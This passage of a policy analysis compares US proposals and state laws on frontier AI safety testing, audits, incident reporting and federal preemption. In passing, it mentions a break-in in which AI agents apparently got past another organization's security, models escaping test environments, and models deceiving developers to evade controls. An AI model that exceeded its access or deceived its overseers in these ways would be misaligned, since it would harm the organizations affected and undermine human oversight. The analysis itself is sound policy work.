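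It is also unclear whether the draft would protect Anthropic from another letter like the one it received in June. The ban on other agencies suspending a model looks broad, but Cimino says the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If so, Commerce could send a similar letter, and the company might have to take its model offline without a judge reviewing the decision.

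### Anthropic's new outline in November

Anthropic promised revisions within days of the leak, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). On November 30, its chief executive published a broader outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). His five principles cover risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, mandatory testing with government power to block unsafe models, and evaluators with employee-like access. They also include limits on development when safeguards fall behind and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to build its successors.

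The outline goes further than the October draft on two points. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would do the testing, and states could pass stricter rules than the federal ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. Companies would also remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules.

Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and plans to try its own 14-day waiting period before using a new model in research. The company appears willing to accept much longer delays only if its rivals must accept them too, which is the usual argument for a law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the outline met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Representative Casar, for example, repeated his call to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

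### OpenAI's requests

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published in June, would base national rules on the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and make the Commerce Department's testing center the main federal body for frontier safety. The center would evaluate models but could not block them. The Institute for Security and Technology contrasts this plan with Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, which would let the government block or reverse a deployment. OpenAI's request for more money for the center follows from its plan, because developers could go ahead with deployment if the center missed its deadline.

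On September 9, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI systems which speed up AI research require "more than voluntary commitments". He asked Congress to pass "mandatory, capability-based" rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reports before it adjourned. He said the rules should apply only to the few well-funded companies with the most capable systems, and should not become a way to restrict open models.

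Lehane also endorsed four California bills that were awaiting the governor's decision, on independent organizations that assess AI risks, standards for AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots, and safety screening by companies that make synthetic DNA. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them but changed its mind because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. OpenAI also requested a rule that would have applied directly to the Hugging Face break-in. It would require a company whose model got past another organization's security and materially accessed its protected systems to notify that organization promptly in writing.

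The essay is less specific about Congress. Lehane praised "serious" proposals there but endorsed none by name, and he did not mention the testing center or its budget. He did not specify the capability level at which the rules would begin or name a body that could stop a release. He said governments should agree on safety standards for when development should slow or stop.

### The administration and the trade associations

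Both companies want to replace the voluntary arrangements that the Trump administration prefers. In June, Amodei said that Executive Order 14409 should go further and require tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The White House asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as coming from "negative forces".

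The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, takes a position closer to the White House's. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends on his assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

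Anthropic, OpenAI and the trade group CCIA have all sought some national uniformity. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* warned, much as CCIA does, that a patchwork of state requirements would slow American companies down. But the two AI developers would accept mandatory audits and reports in exchange. They already publish safety frameworks and admit outside testers, so a law would mostly impose their existing practices on competitors that do less.

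### How much weight to give the companies' advice

The companies' technical knowledge shows most in the rules on what evaluators should see and how developers should handle a model that escapes its test environment. Anthropic's proposals on these points are detailed, and some improve on the FRONTIER Act. Its October draft is much weaker on licensing evaluators, setting binding standards and stopping a model, all of which would give the government power over the company.

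Self-interest is an obvious explanation. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq in November, and a sudden suspension would hurt its shareholders as well as its customers. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares in September, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The companies may also fear an unpredictable administration, which would be reasonable given the events of 2026, but that fear does little to justify letting evaluators certify themselves. Bullock suspects Anthropic trusts itself to choose a good evaluator, and asks whether it would trust OpenAI to do the same.

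The companies' advice is most credible when it goes against their interests. Congress should take seriously Anthropic's June suggestion of assigning evaluators at random, because it would prevent Anthropic from choosing its own. OpenAI's support for audit bills it had not endorsed before also deserves some weight. But Congress should treat the high threshold for halting a model as an opening offer. Cimino said the draft does not include everything Anthropic would like to see become law.

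### The example developer under Anthropic's draft

The example developer averages about $2.7 billion a year in revenue and $4 billion in AI spending, so it easily meets the criteria in Anthropic's framework. It chooses a registered evaluator and pays it a fixed fee. Suppose the evaluator finishes on day 20 and has found a way around the safeguards, as in the FRONTIER Act example.

If the evaluator considers the danger serious but not imminent, Commerce could not ask a judge to halt the model on that basis, and the company could launch on day 45. If the danger seems imminent, the evaluator must tell Commerce by day 23. Commerce would be ready to file its request a week later. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could have halted the model at that point. A judge who ruled within two weeks would decide on day 44, one day before the launch. If the judge took three weeks and issued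 no temporary order, the model would have been on sale for six days, and if the company had published the weights, the ruling would come too late.

Commerce might well lose, because it would have to show that a model that succeeded on a practice network posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, while the company would describe its lost sales.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, a model would go to the Commerce Department's testing center, but its developer could release it even after a bad report. Under Amodei's November outline, the government could block a model that failed its tests. If the model passed, customers could start using it 45 days into a 60-day wait, but the developer's researchers could not use it to build a successor until the 60 days ended.

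## State laws on developer testing in California, New York and Illinois

OpenAI's blueprint would base national rules on three state laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect a year later. All three make developers publish how they manage catastrophic risk and report serious incidents. California governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Illinois governor JB Pritzker said on signing SB 315 that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had so far been unwilling (WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026)).

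### Who the laws cover and what they require

The laws are close copies of one another. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that California and New York require the same frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. Illinois follows them. For the two newer laws, the table relies on the texts themselves, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. For California, it relies mainly on Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) and Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025).

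| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | Same | Same |
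| Due by the day of release | Transparency report; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
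| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year for large developers |

A large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. A smaller frontier developer needs no framework, and its transparency report can contain little more than the model's release date, contact details, supported languages and output types, and intended uses and restrictions.

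None of the states counts spending when classifying developers by size, so a research company with no revenue yet would be a smaller developer, as it would under the FRONTIER Act. It would face no fines under these laws, because the penalty provisions apply only to large developers. The company would still have to report a serious incident, but the attorney general could not use these provisions to punish it for failing to do so.

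The computing threshold also has a gap. It counts the operations used to fine-tune an earlier model, but a company can build a small model by distillation, which may take far less computing. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature first passed defined distillation, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The final text doesn't mention it.

### The developer still chooses the tests

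Each law lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the company's safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its security for model weights. But the thresholds are those "used by the large frontier developer". None of the three states names a test, requires a minimum effort to elicit a model's abilities or sets a score above which the company must hold the model back. New York's wording is a little stricter because a company must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while Illinois requires only a description of its approach.

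The ban on developers making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk may matter more than the list, although it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. A company that hid an alarming test result behind a reassuring summary would run a serious legal risk, but it would be much harder to catch if it had tested the model half-heartedly and reported the low score accurately.

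Developers do not need a state's approval to release a model. They can publish the transparency report at launch and need not show it to officials or customers earlier. A large developer must summarize its risk assessments and their results and disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but not what those evaluators found. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have reported that the British institute had tested Astra without mentioning the simulated supply-chain attacks. Developers can also redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security if they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

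From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement identifies the company's owners, offices and contact people. This requirement resembles a license, but the agencies cannot reject a statement because they consider a model dangerous. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026)). Both laws also say the statement must contain all the information the agency requires, and an ambitious agency might try to use this wording to ask about safety tests.

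California and New York both came close to a stricter rule. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Newsom vetoed it. He then convened a group of experts whose recommendations SB 53 carries out. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

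The first version of the RAISE Act would similarly have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. Fines would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). It has no ban, and its fines are a tenth as large.

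Under the ban, companies rather than officials would still have made the first judgment about each release. But a court could have ruled afterwards that a launch was unreasonable even if the company had followed its framework perfectly.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

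The audit assesses compliance, not adequacy, and the auditor has no duty to test a model. The auditor reports whether the company "substantially complied" with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, including the duty to follow its own framework. The report must explain any material deviation, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The review of internal controls could be valuable, because an auditor might discover that the safety team had no real authority to delay a launch.

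Illinois will not license auditors, but they must follow generally accepted auditing standards and show competence, including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. A large accounting firm could presumably qualify by hiring specialists. A small research group like METR already has the specialists but may have to learn how to conduct a formal audit. Lawmakers clarified these qualifications partly in response to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

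The developer picks the auditor and pays it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell the company other services. The report must disclose any conflicts of interest among individual auditors, but the act doesn't require those auditors to step aside. These rules are similar to those in the FRONTIER Act's section on compliance audits, and they have the same flaw as the pollution audits in Gujarat, where the audited companies also picked and paid their auditors.

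Illinois guarantees auditors only the unredacted materials reasonably necessary for the audit, while the federal bill would give a company's compliance auditor access to its records, staff and systems. Under the Illinois law, an auditor who wanted to interview an engineer about a skipped test might need the company's consent.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general and the emergency agency also get a redacted copy, so state officials have no clear right to read the required audit in full. The act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. Because audits are annual and not tied to launches, a model could be on sale for most of a year before anyone outside the company checks how it was tested.

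Illinois's audit requirement fills a gap in the California and New York laws. If a developer in California breaks its own framework, the attorney general has to find out from an employee, a journalist or an investigation. In Illinois, the auditor has to describe the breach in a report that goes to the attorney general, who can then seek up to $1 million for it. Employees in Illinois and California can also report dangers through an anonymous channel inside the company, but the law protects them from retaliation only if they work on the risk of critical safety incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

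### California's verifiers and auditor registry

California doesn't require audits of frontier developers, but on September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws to regulate the people who might perform them. OpenAI endorsed both laws the same day. CIO Dive reported that Jerry McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, argued for more oversight as the public learns about the technology's risks.

The enacted text of SB 813 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to work out how to designate independent verification organizations. An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider the applicant's technical staff, independence from the companies it assesses and handling of conflicts of interest. A verifier may charge the company it assesses a market-rate fee, as long as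 the fee doesn't depend on the outcome.

These verifiers share a name with the ones in the FRONTIER Act, but they have much less power. No developer has to hire one, and California will not certify any model based on a verifier's report. The agency must also publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

The legal benefit of hiring a private verifier shrank as the bill moved through the legislature. Suppose a model assessed by an approved private body helps criminals shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer. Under an early draft, certification would have been a defense that could defeat the hospital's claim. Under a later draft, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care, and the hospital would have had to prove otherwise. In the law as enacted, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law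 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the developer can show the audit to the jury, but the jury can disregard it.

A company could probably have used a good audit as evidence without SB 813, so following an approved standard brings only a small benefit. It is also unclear from the bill's text whether an approved verifier's private method counts as such a standard, because the agency and its working groups have to identify standards while each verifier proposes its own methods.

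The legislature probably chose the better rule, since a strong legal shield would have given every developer a reason to look for the most lenient verifier. Without that shield, though, few developers may hire a verifier unless insurers or large customers require it.

California's AB 1405 requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering. A covered audit is one that examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law.

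Registered auditors may not assess their own work or assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Individual auditors may not negotiate for a job there during the audit. Registered auditors must keep their evidence for ten years. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor from the registry after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem. Licensed accountants can satisfy most of these rules by following their own profession's standards.

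AB 1405's most useful provision for frontier testing may be its requirement that each report describe the audit's limitations, including material gaps in the auditor's access and evidence. OpenAI's pilot agreements let the company withhold some information from its assessors. A reader of an AB 1405 report should at least learn that such a gap exists, but the auditor has to give the report only to the audited company, so outside readers depend on that company to share it.

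California's auditor registry opens a year after the Illinois audits begin. Many of those audits will probably take place in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, and examine frameworks that California law also requires. AB 1405 exempts audits under other statutes that take effect before it does, but it is unclear whether the exemption covers other states' laws. If it doesn't, an auditor conducting an Illinois audit in San Francisco may also have to register in California.

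### What compliance has shown so far

Only California's SB 53 has been in force long enough to produce evidence, and much of that evidence is confidential. Companies send incident reports and summaries of internal risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must publish an annual report with anonymized information about incidents, starting in January 2027. New York's first such report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by the start of 2029.

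Most of the leading companies had published frameworks before California's SB 53 took effect. New York's legislature acknowledged this but found that some developers disclosed too little. SB 53's main effect has been to turn a voluntary document into one that a company can be fined for breaking, such as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

California's SB 53 was in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The law allows such a change if the company publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The law thus gave the public an explanation to dispute but left the decision to Anthropic.

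The Hugging Face break-in in July exposed a larger weakness in how all three states define a critical safety incident. The definition covers four kinds of event. In the first, someone steals or tampers with a model's weights and causes death or injury. In the second, a catastrophic risk materializes. In the third, a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior.

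The break-in caused no death, injury or billion-dollar loss, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents' conduct met the fourth definition, and its lawyers could have argued either way. The most widely discussed AI safety incident of the year therefore did not clearly trigger the country's only reporting law then in force. The notification rule OpenAI has since proposed would be a sensible addition to all three statutes.

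California's November lawsuit against OpenAI will show more about enforcement, since it rests partly on the same break-in. Even if a court treated all 80 incidents the attorney general cites as separate violations of SB 53, the maximum penalty would be $80 million. Attorneys general in California and New York can also use older, general powers to ask a court to stop unlawful business practices, and an injunction would worry a large developer far more than the fines would.

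### What a state can do, and what it lacks

State legislatures have general authority to regulate businesses, whereas the Commerce Department had to stretch its export rules to cover Claude Fable 5. State enforcers don't answer to the president, so California could sue OpenAI in the same autumn that the White House was relying on a voluntary accord with the company. Three state attorneys general can act, so a developer on good terms with one government may still face enforcement by another.

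One state's rules can also affect what a developer does in other states. A developer will rarely write a separate framework for each state, so an Illinois auditor will in practice check the framework that governs the company's models everywhere. New York's 72-hour deadline will probably become the working deadline for any company that does business there.

New York has also addressed the kind of funding shortage that has weakened the Commerce Department's testing center by requiring large developers to pay its new AI office's operating costs in proportional shares. Illinois will charge similar fees. If eight companies equally split a $10 million annual budget, the size of the federal center's, each would pay $1.25 million. The New York office can also write regulations. It is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and has enforced cybersecurity rules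 on them since 2017.

None of the three laws creates a testing team or gives officials the right to examine a model. State agencies will read what developers send them, and they will need technical staff even to notice what is missing. They compete for those staff with AI companies and the federal government.

States also lack classified information, such as how a model scored on the NSA's benchmark or what foreign intelligence services are doing with similar models. New York and Illinois let their agencies pass incident reports to federal authorities, but no federal agency has to send anything back. Classified information matters most for assessing weapons and cyberattack risks, and less for checking whether a company ran the tests it promised.

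New York's office can let developers meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. Illinois would accept federal compliance in place of its whole act, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits at least as strict as its own. Executive Order 14409 would not qualify. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audits might, if Congress passed the bill without displacing the state laws.

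### The example developer in three states

Suppose the example developer plans to launch in June 2028, when all three laws fully apply. It easily qualifies as a large developer in each state. It has published a framework and filed its statements in New York and Illinois.

When the developer discovers that the model can carry out a serious cyberattack, it doesn't have to tell any state, because a result on a practice network is not an incident. If it uses the model internally, the finding might appear in its next quarterly summary, which has about an even chance of falling due within the 45 days. On launch day, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment, but it can leave out technical details that would help attackers.

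Whether the company must test its safeguards before launch depends on its framework. If the framework promises such a test and the company skips it, each state could fine it up to $1 million for a first violation. The maximum fines total $3 million, about ten hours of the company's average revenue. An Illinois auditor who started work in October might report the lapse around the end of the year, six months after customers got the model. If the framework promises no such test, the launch is lawful in all three states and the auditor has no deviation to report.

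If a customer used the model to shut down a hospital chain's computers, causing $200 million in losses but no injuries, the company would not have to report the attack to any of the three states. The harm would be too small to count as a catastrophic risk, and the company would not have lost control of the model.

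## Which state rules would survive a federal law

Congress could override all three state laws or leave them in force and add to them. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can specify in a bill how much state law it displaces. If it doesn't, the courts must decide whether a state rule conflicts with the federal one.

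### One deadline under a ceiling and under a floor

From January 2027, New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft that developed into the FRONTIER Act, would have given them 15 days. If Congress had passed that deadline as a ceiling, which bars stricter state rules, New York could not enforce its 72-hour limit, and a company could legally report on the 14th day. If Congress had passed it as a floor, which displaces only weaker state rules, New York could keep its deadline, but the federal one would override a state deadline of 30 days. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states set a higher minimum.

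A federal floor sets minimum requirements and lets states add stricter ones. Few national companies would keep one reporting schedule for New York and another for everywhere else, so the strictest state tends to set the practice for the whole country. For this reason, state lawmakers favor floors and trade associations oppose them.

Congress can also block state rules without setting any federal rule in their place. A moratorium proposed in 2025 would have barred states for ten years, later cut to five, from enforcing most laws that restrict or regulate AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. The vote probably overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Since then, the main preemption bills in Congress have offered some federal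 rules in exchange.

### Attempts without a statute

The administration then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge those laws in court. States whose AI laws were deemed "onerous" would also lose access to money from a federal broadband program that was not spent on building networks.

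An order like this cannot cancel a state law. The president can direct federal lawyers to challenge the law in court, but they need a judge to agree that it conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute or regulation. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this point within days of the signing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

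On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement saying that federal regulation implicitly overrides state AI laws, such as Colorado's, wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement only explains how an agency interprets the law, and courts are free to interpret it differently. The FTC's theory would also be difficult to apply to California's SB 53 or the laws modeled on it, because no federal statute governs the testing of AI models before release, which leaves little for these laws to conflict with.

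Colorado's law would have been the obvious test case. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, but on May 14, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker, notice-based replacement. According to EPIC, the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still listed a court ruling on the task force's or the FTC's arguments as something to watch for.

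A 2023 Supreme Court decision suggests that the states are in a fairly strong position. The Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the affected farms were in other states. After that ruling, the federal government would struggle to argue that SB 53 is unconstitutional only because it changes what companies do outside California.

Political pressure has achieved more against state AI rules than litigation has. In February, the White House told the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a frontier AI bill by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, and called the bill "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The governors of New York and Illinois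 still signed their frontier laws after the executive order, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although the trade group CCIA had asked him to veto it.

### The clauses in Congress

The June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have barred states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It made exceptions for laws that apply generally, common-law lawsuits, and rules on what happens once a model is deployed. The ban would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it.

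According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, Trahan's office expected the clause to preempt a California law on publishing summaries of training data and part of another on watermarks. It said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would instead be "federalized". The bill did not distinguish between preempted and "federalized" laws, and states could no longer enforce their own text in either case. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned a floor into a "federal ceiling".

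The clause also covered every AI model, while the frontier duties that were supposed to replace state law began at 10^26 training operations and $50 million in revenue. A company that used more efficient training to match the example developer's model with 0.75 × 10^26 operations would have had no federal duties under those rules, and for three years no state could have regulated how it built or tested the model.

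A time limit on preemption does not guarantee that it will end. In 1998 Congress banned state taxes on internet access for three years, then kept renewing the ban and made it permanent in 2016. Under the June draft, preemption and licensed audits would both have ended after three years, which would have given the industry's opponents something to bargain with. But if Congress had renewed only the preemption clause, companies would have remained exempt from the preempted state rules after the audits ended.

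#### Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act

The July bill replaced this clause with one that is narrower but has no time limit. Section 9 of the U.S. House text bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosure about catastrophic risk, audits and other outside assessments, and reports of safety incidents. Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets.

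Section 9 of the later bill has no expiry date, and the sponsors' summary mentions none, though some coverage has applied the three-year limit to this bill too. Keith reported that Fiefia criticized a three-year provision in the bill at a panel on December 1, saying that three years is "a lifetime in AI". Because Section 9 would bind the states until Congress changed it, Fiefia's concern about timing applies to this bill more strongly than he suggested.

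Courts will have trouble interpreting the word "new." It could mean duties that a state adds after the bill becomes law, which would leave SB 53 in force, or duties beyond those in the bill. The bill bans states from enforcing such rules as well as adopting them, which favors the second reading, as do the sponsors' stated targets. Even under that reading, a state could copy a federal duty word for word and argue that it had imposed nothing new.

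The bill would give large developers a year after enactment to publish a federal framework and hire a compliance auditor, but nothing in section 9 delays preemption until then. If the bill became law in March 2027, California could lose its power to enforce SB 53's framework rules that month, and the federal replacement might not bind anyone until March 2028. Congress could close this gap by adding one sentence that delays preemption until the federal requirements take effect.

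States would keep many of their rules. Section 9 would not preempt laws that don't target AI developers, rules for companies that only use AI, protections for minors or the states' own purchasing rules. It also would not preempt employee protections, so the California and Illinois whistleblower rules should survive. New York and Illinois could probably still collect their ownership statements, because these aren't about catastrophic risk. Fiefia's Utah bill would lose its public safety plans and incident reports, but its child protection plans and its right for whistleblowers to sue would probably survive.

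State attorneys general would also gain a role in enforcing the federal rules. Those who opted in would receive reports and could sue for the bill's daily penalties. Congress could limit that power by following the June draft, whose audit section would have stopped a state's suit whenever the US attorney general sued over the same violation. An administration friendly to a developer could have filed a modest case, settled it and left the state with nothing to pursue.

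#### Trahan's floor and its rivals

Trahan's November 19 summary turns section 9 into what she calls "floor preemption", meaning the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. The bipartisan House outline by Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer would also let states set stricter rules. Anthropic's October draft would override many state rules in the same three areas as section 9, but its chief executive's November outline would allow stricter state rules.

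If the federal law sets only a minimum standard, someone has to decide which state laws are stricter. Suppose the federal law gives developers three days to report an incident, while a state gives them five but requires reports of more kinds of incident. If a court compares the laws duty by duty, it would strike down the state's longer deadline but keep its wider definition. Developers would then have to report more kinds of incident within three days, a combination neither legislature voted for. If the court compares the laws as a whole, it has to decide whether two extra days matter more than a few extra kinds of incident. Congress could let the Commerce Department decide instead, but an administration that dislikes state AI laws might find all of them weaker. It would be simpler to let states enforce any duty that a company can meet while also obeying the federal law.

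### On which side of the line testing falls

Many people who favor a national standard would let states regulate how AI is used and Congress regulate how it is developed. This division is easy to apply to a law on whether landlords may screen tenants with AI, but harder for a requirement to test a model before release, because the testing takes place during development and is meant to protect people after deployment.

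The June draft settled the question against the states. Its definition of development includes the work done before deployment to evaluate a model and decide whether it meets the applicable safety thresholds. Testing before release and the decision to release would therefore both have counted as development.

A state might have tried to get around this by banning anyone from offering untested models to its residents, instead of ordering developers to test them, since the draft preserved state laws on the "offering" of AI products. The Supreme Court rejected a similar approach in 2012. Federal law bars states from adding to the federal rules on how slaughterhouses operate, and California had banned the sale of meat from pigs too sick or injured to walk. The Court held unanimously that the sales ban in effect told slaughterhouses how to handle the pigs. A court would probably treat a ban on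 offering untested models the same way, although the draft's explicit protection for rules on offering would give the state a better argument than California had.

The Future of Privacy Forum expects similar trouble with other AI laws. A state could probably still regulate how companies offer chatbots to the public, but the federal law might override a state chatbot law that required changes to a model's training or testing.

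If testing counts as development, a state can no longer decide which tests a developer runs, how hard the developer tries to elicit dangerous abilities, what result is acceptable or whether the model may go on sale. The state can still regulate the model's users, and victims can still sue after the harm, but the state cannot require tests that might prevent it.

Section 9 of the July bill draws the line differently. It covers publishing test results and letting outsiders test a model, but does not mention a developer's duty to run its own tests. The vetoed California bill of 2024 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. A new law that contained only such a ban, without requiring reports or outside audits, would seem to fall outside all three areas. The bill would therefore displace the mild transparency laws that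 states have passed but leave room for the much stricter laws that two governors refused to sign.

The sponsors probably didn't intend to let state bans on release survive. Developers would argue that such a ban conflicts with the federal law's purpose. They could point to the clause protecting state rules on use, which applies only if those rules impose no duties on developers over testing or release. They might win, but courts are usually reluctant to infer that Congress displaced more state law than it listed, so a state would have a real chance of keeping its ban.

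The table gives the most likely reading of each version. No state currently has a rule of the kind in the third row.

| State rule | June draft | July bill, section 9 | Trahan's floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must publish a safety framework | Falls | Falls | Survives if stricter |
| Developers must hire an outside auditor | Falls | Falls | Survives if stricter |
| Developers must test their own models and withhold those that fail | Falls | Probably survives | Survives |
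| Employers may not punish staff who report dangers | Unclear | Survives | Survives if stricter |
| State agencies may buy only tested models | Probably survives | Survives | Survives |

Under section 9, a state could make outside testing a condition of its software contracts. Companies could decline to sell to that state, but most would not want to lose a customer as large as California.

### One rulebook or fifty

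CCIA, an industry association, argues for a single national standard. Its president, Matt Schruers, says state laws already conflict, for example by requiring companies to verify users' ages while limiting the personal data they may collect to do it. He says small businesses suffer most and may withdraw from some states. Broadband Breakfast reports that the association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, 131 of which became law.

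These costs are real, but they have little to do with testing frontier models. The three frontier laws impose nearly identical duties, and their heavier requirements begin at $500 million in revenue. CCIA's $600 billion estimate is also a poor guide here because it covers state AI laws in general. Even if its assumptions about AI adoption were right, a clause limited to catastrophic risk would deliver only a small part of the savings, if any.

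The better argument for one rulebook is about what states might do next. If 20 states each required their own testers to attack a model before release, a developer would have to give 20 teams access to its most sensitive systems, and one slow or badly run state office could delay a national launch. A catastrophe would also cross state lines, and the federal government has the classified information needed to judge some of the risks. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent such a patchwork of state rules.

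Fiefia argues that the states acted when Congress did not, and that Congress can learn from the results. The FRONTIER Act supports his argument, since its frameworks, transparency reports and yearly compliance audits closely resemble requirements states had already passed. In June he joined 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states, in a letter opposing the draft's three-year freeze. They warned that the industry would "weaponize such a provision in court" against other state measures, which is a reasonable fear because the line around development is so unclear.

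But the states have experimented less than he implies. New York and Illinois largely copied California, and only the Illinois audit is substantially different. Fiefia also accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Section 9 divides the work in roughly that way, so his disagreement with the bill is narrower than it sounds. It is mostly about whether states should have to stop before Congress has shown that it can do the job.

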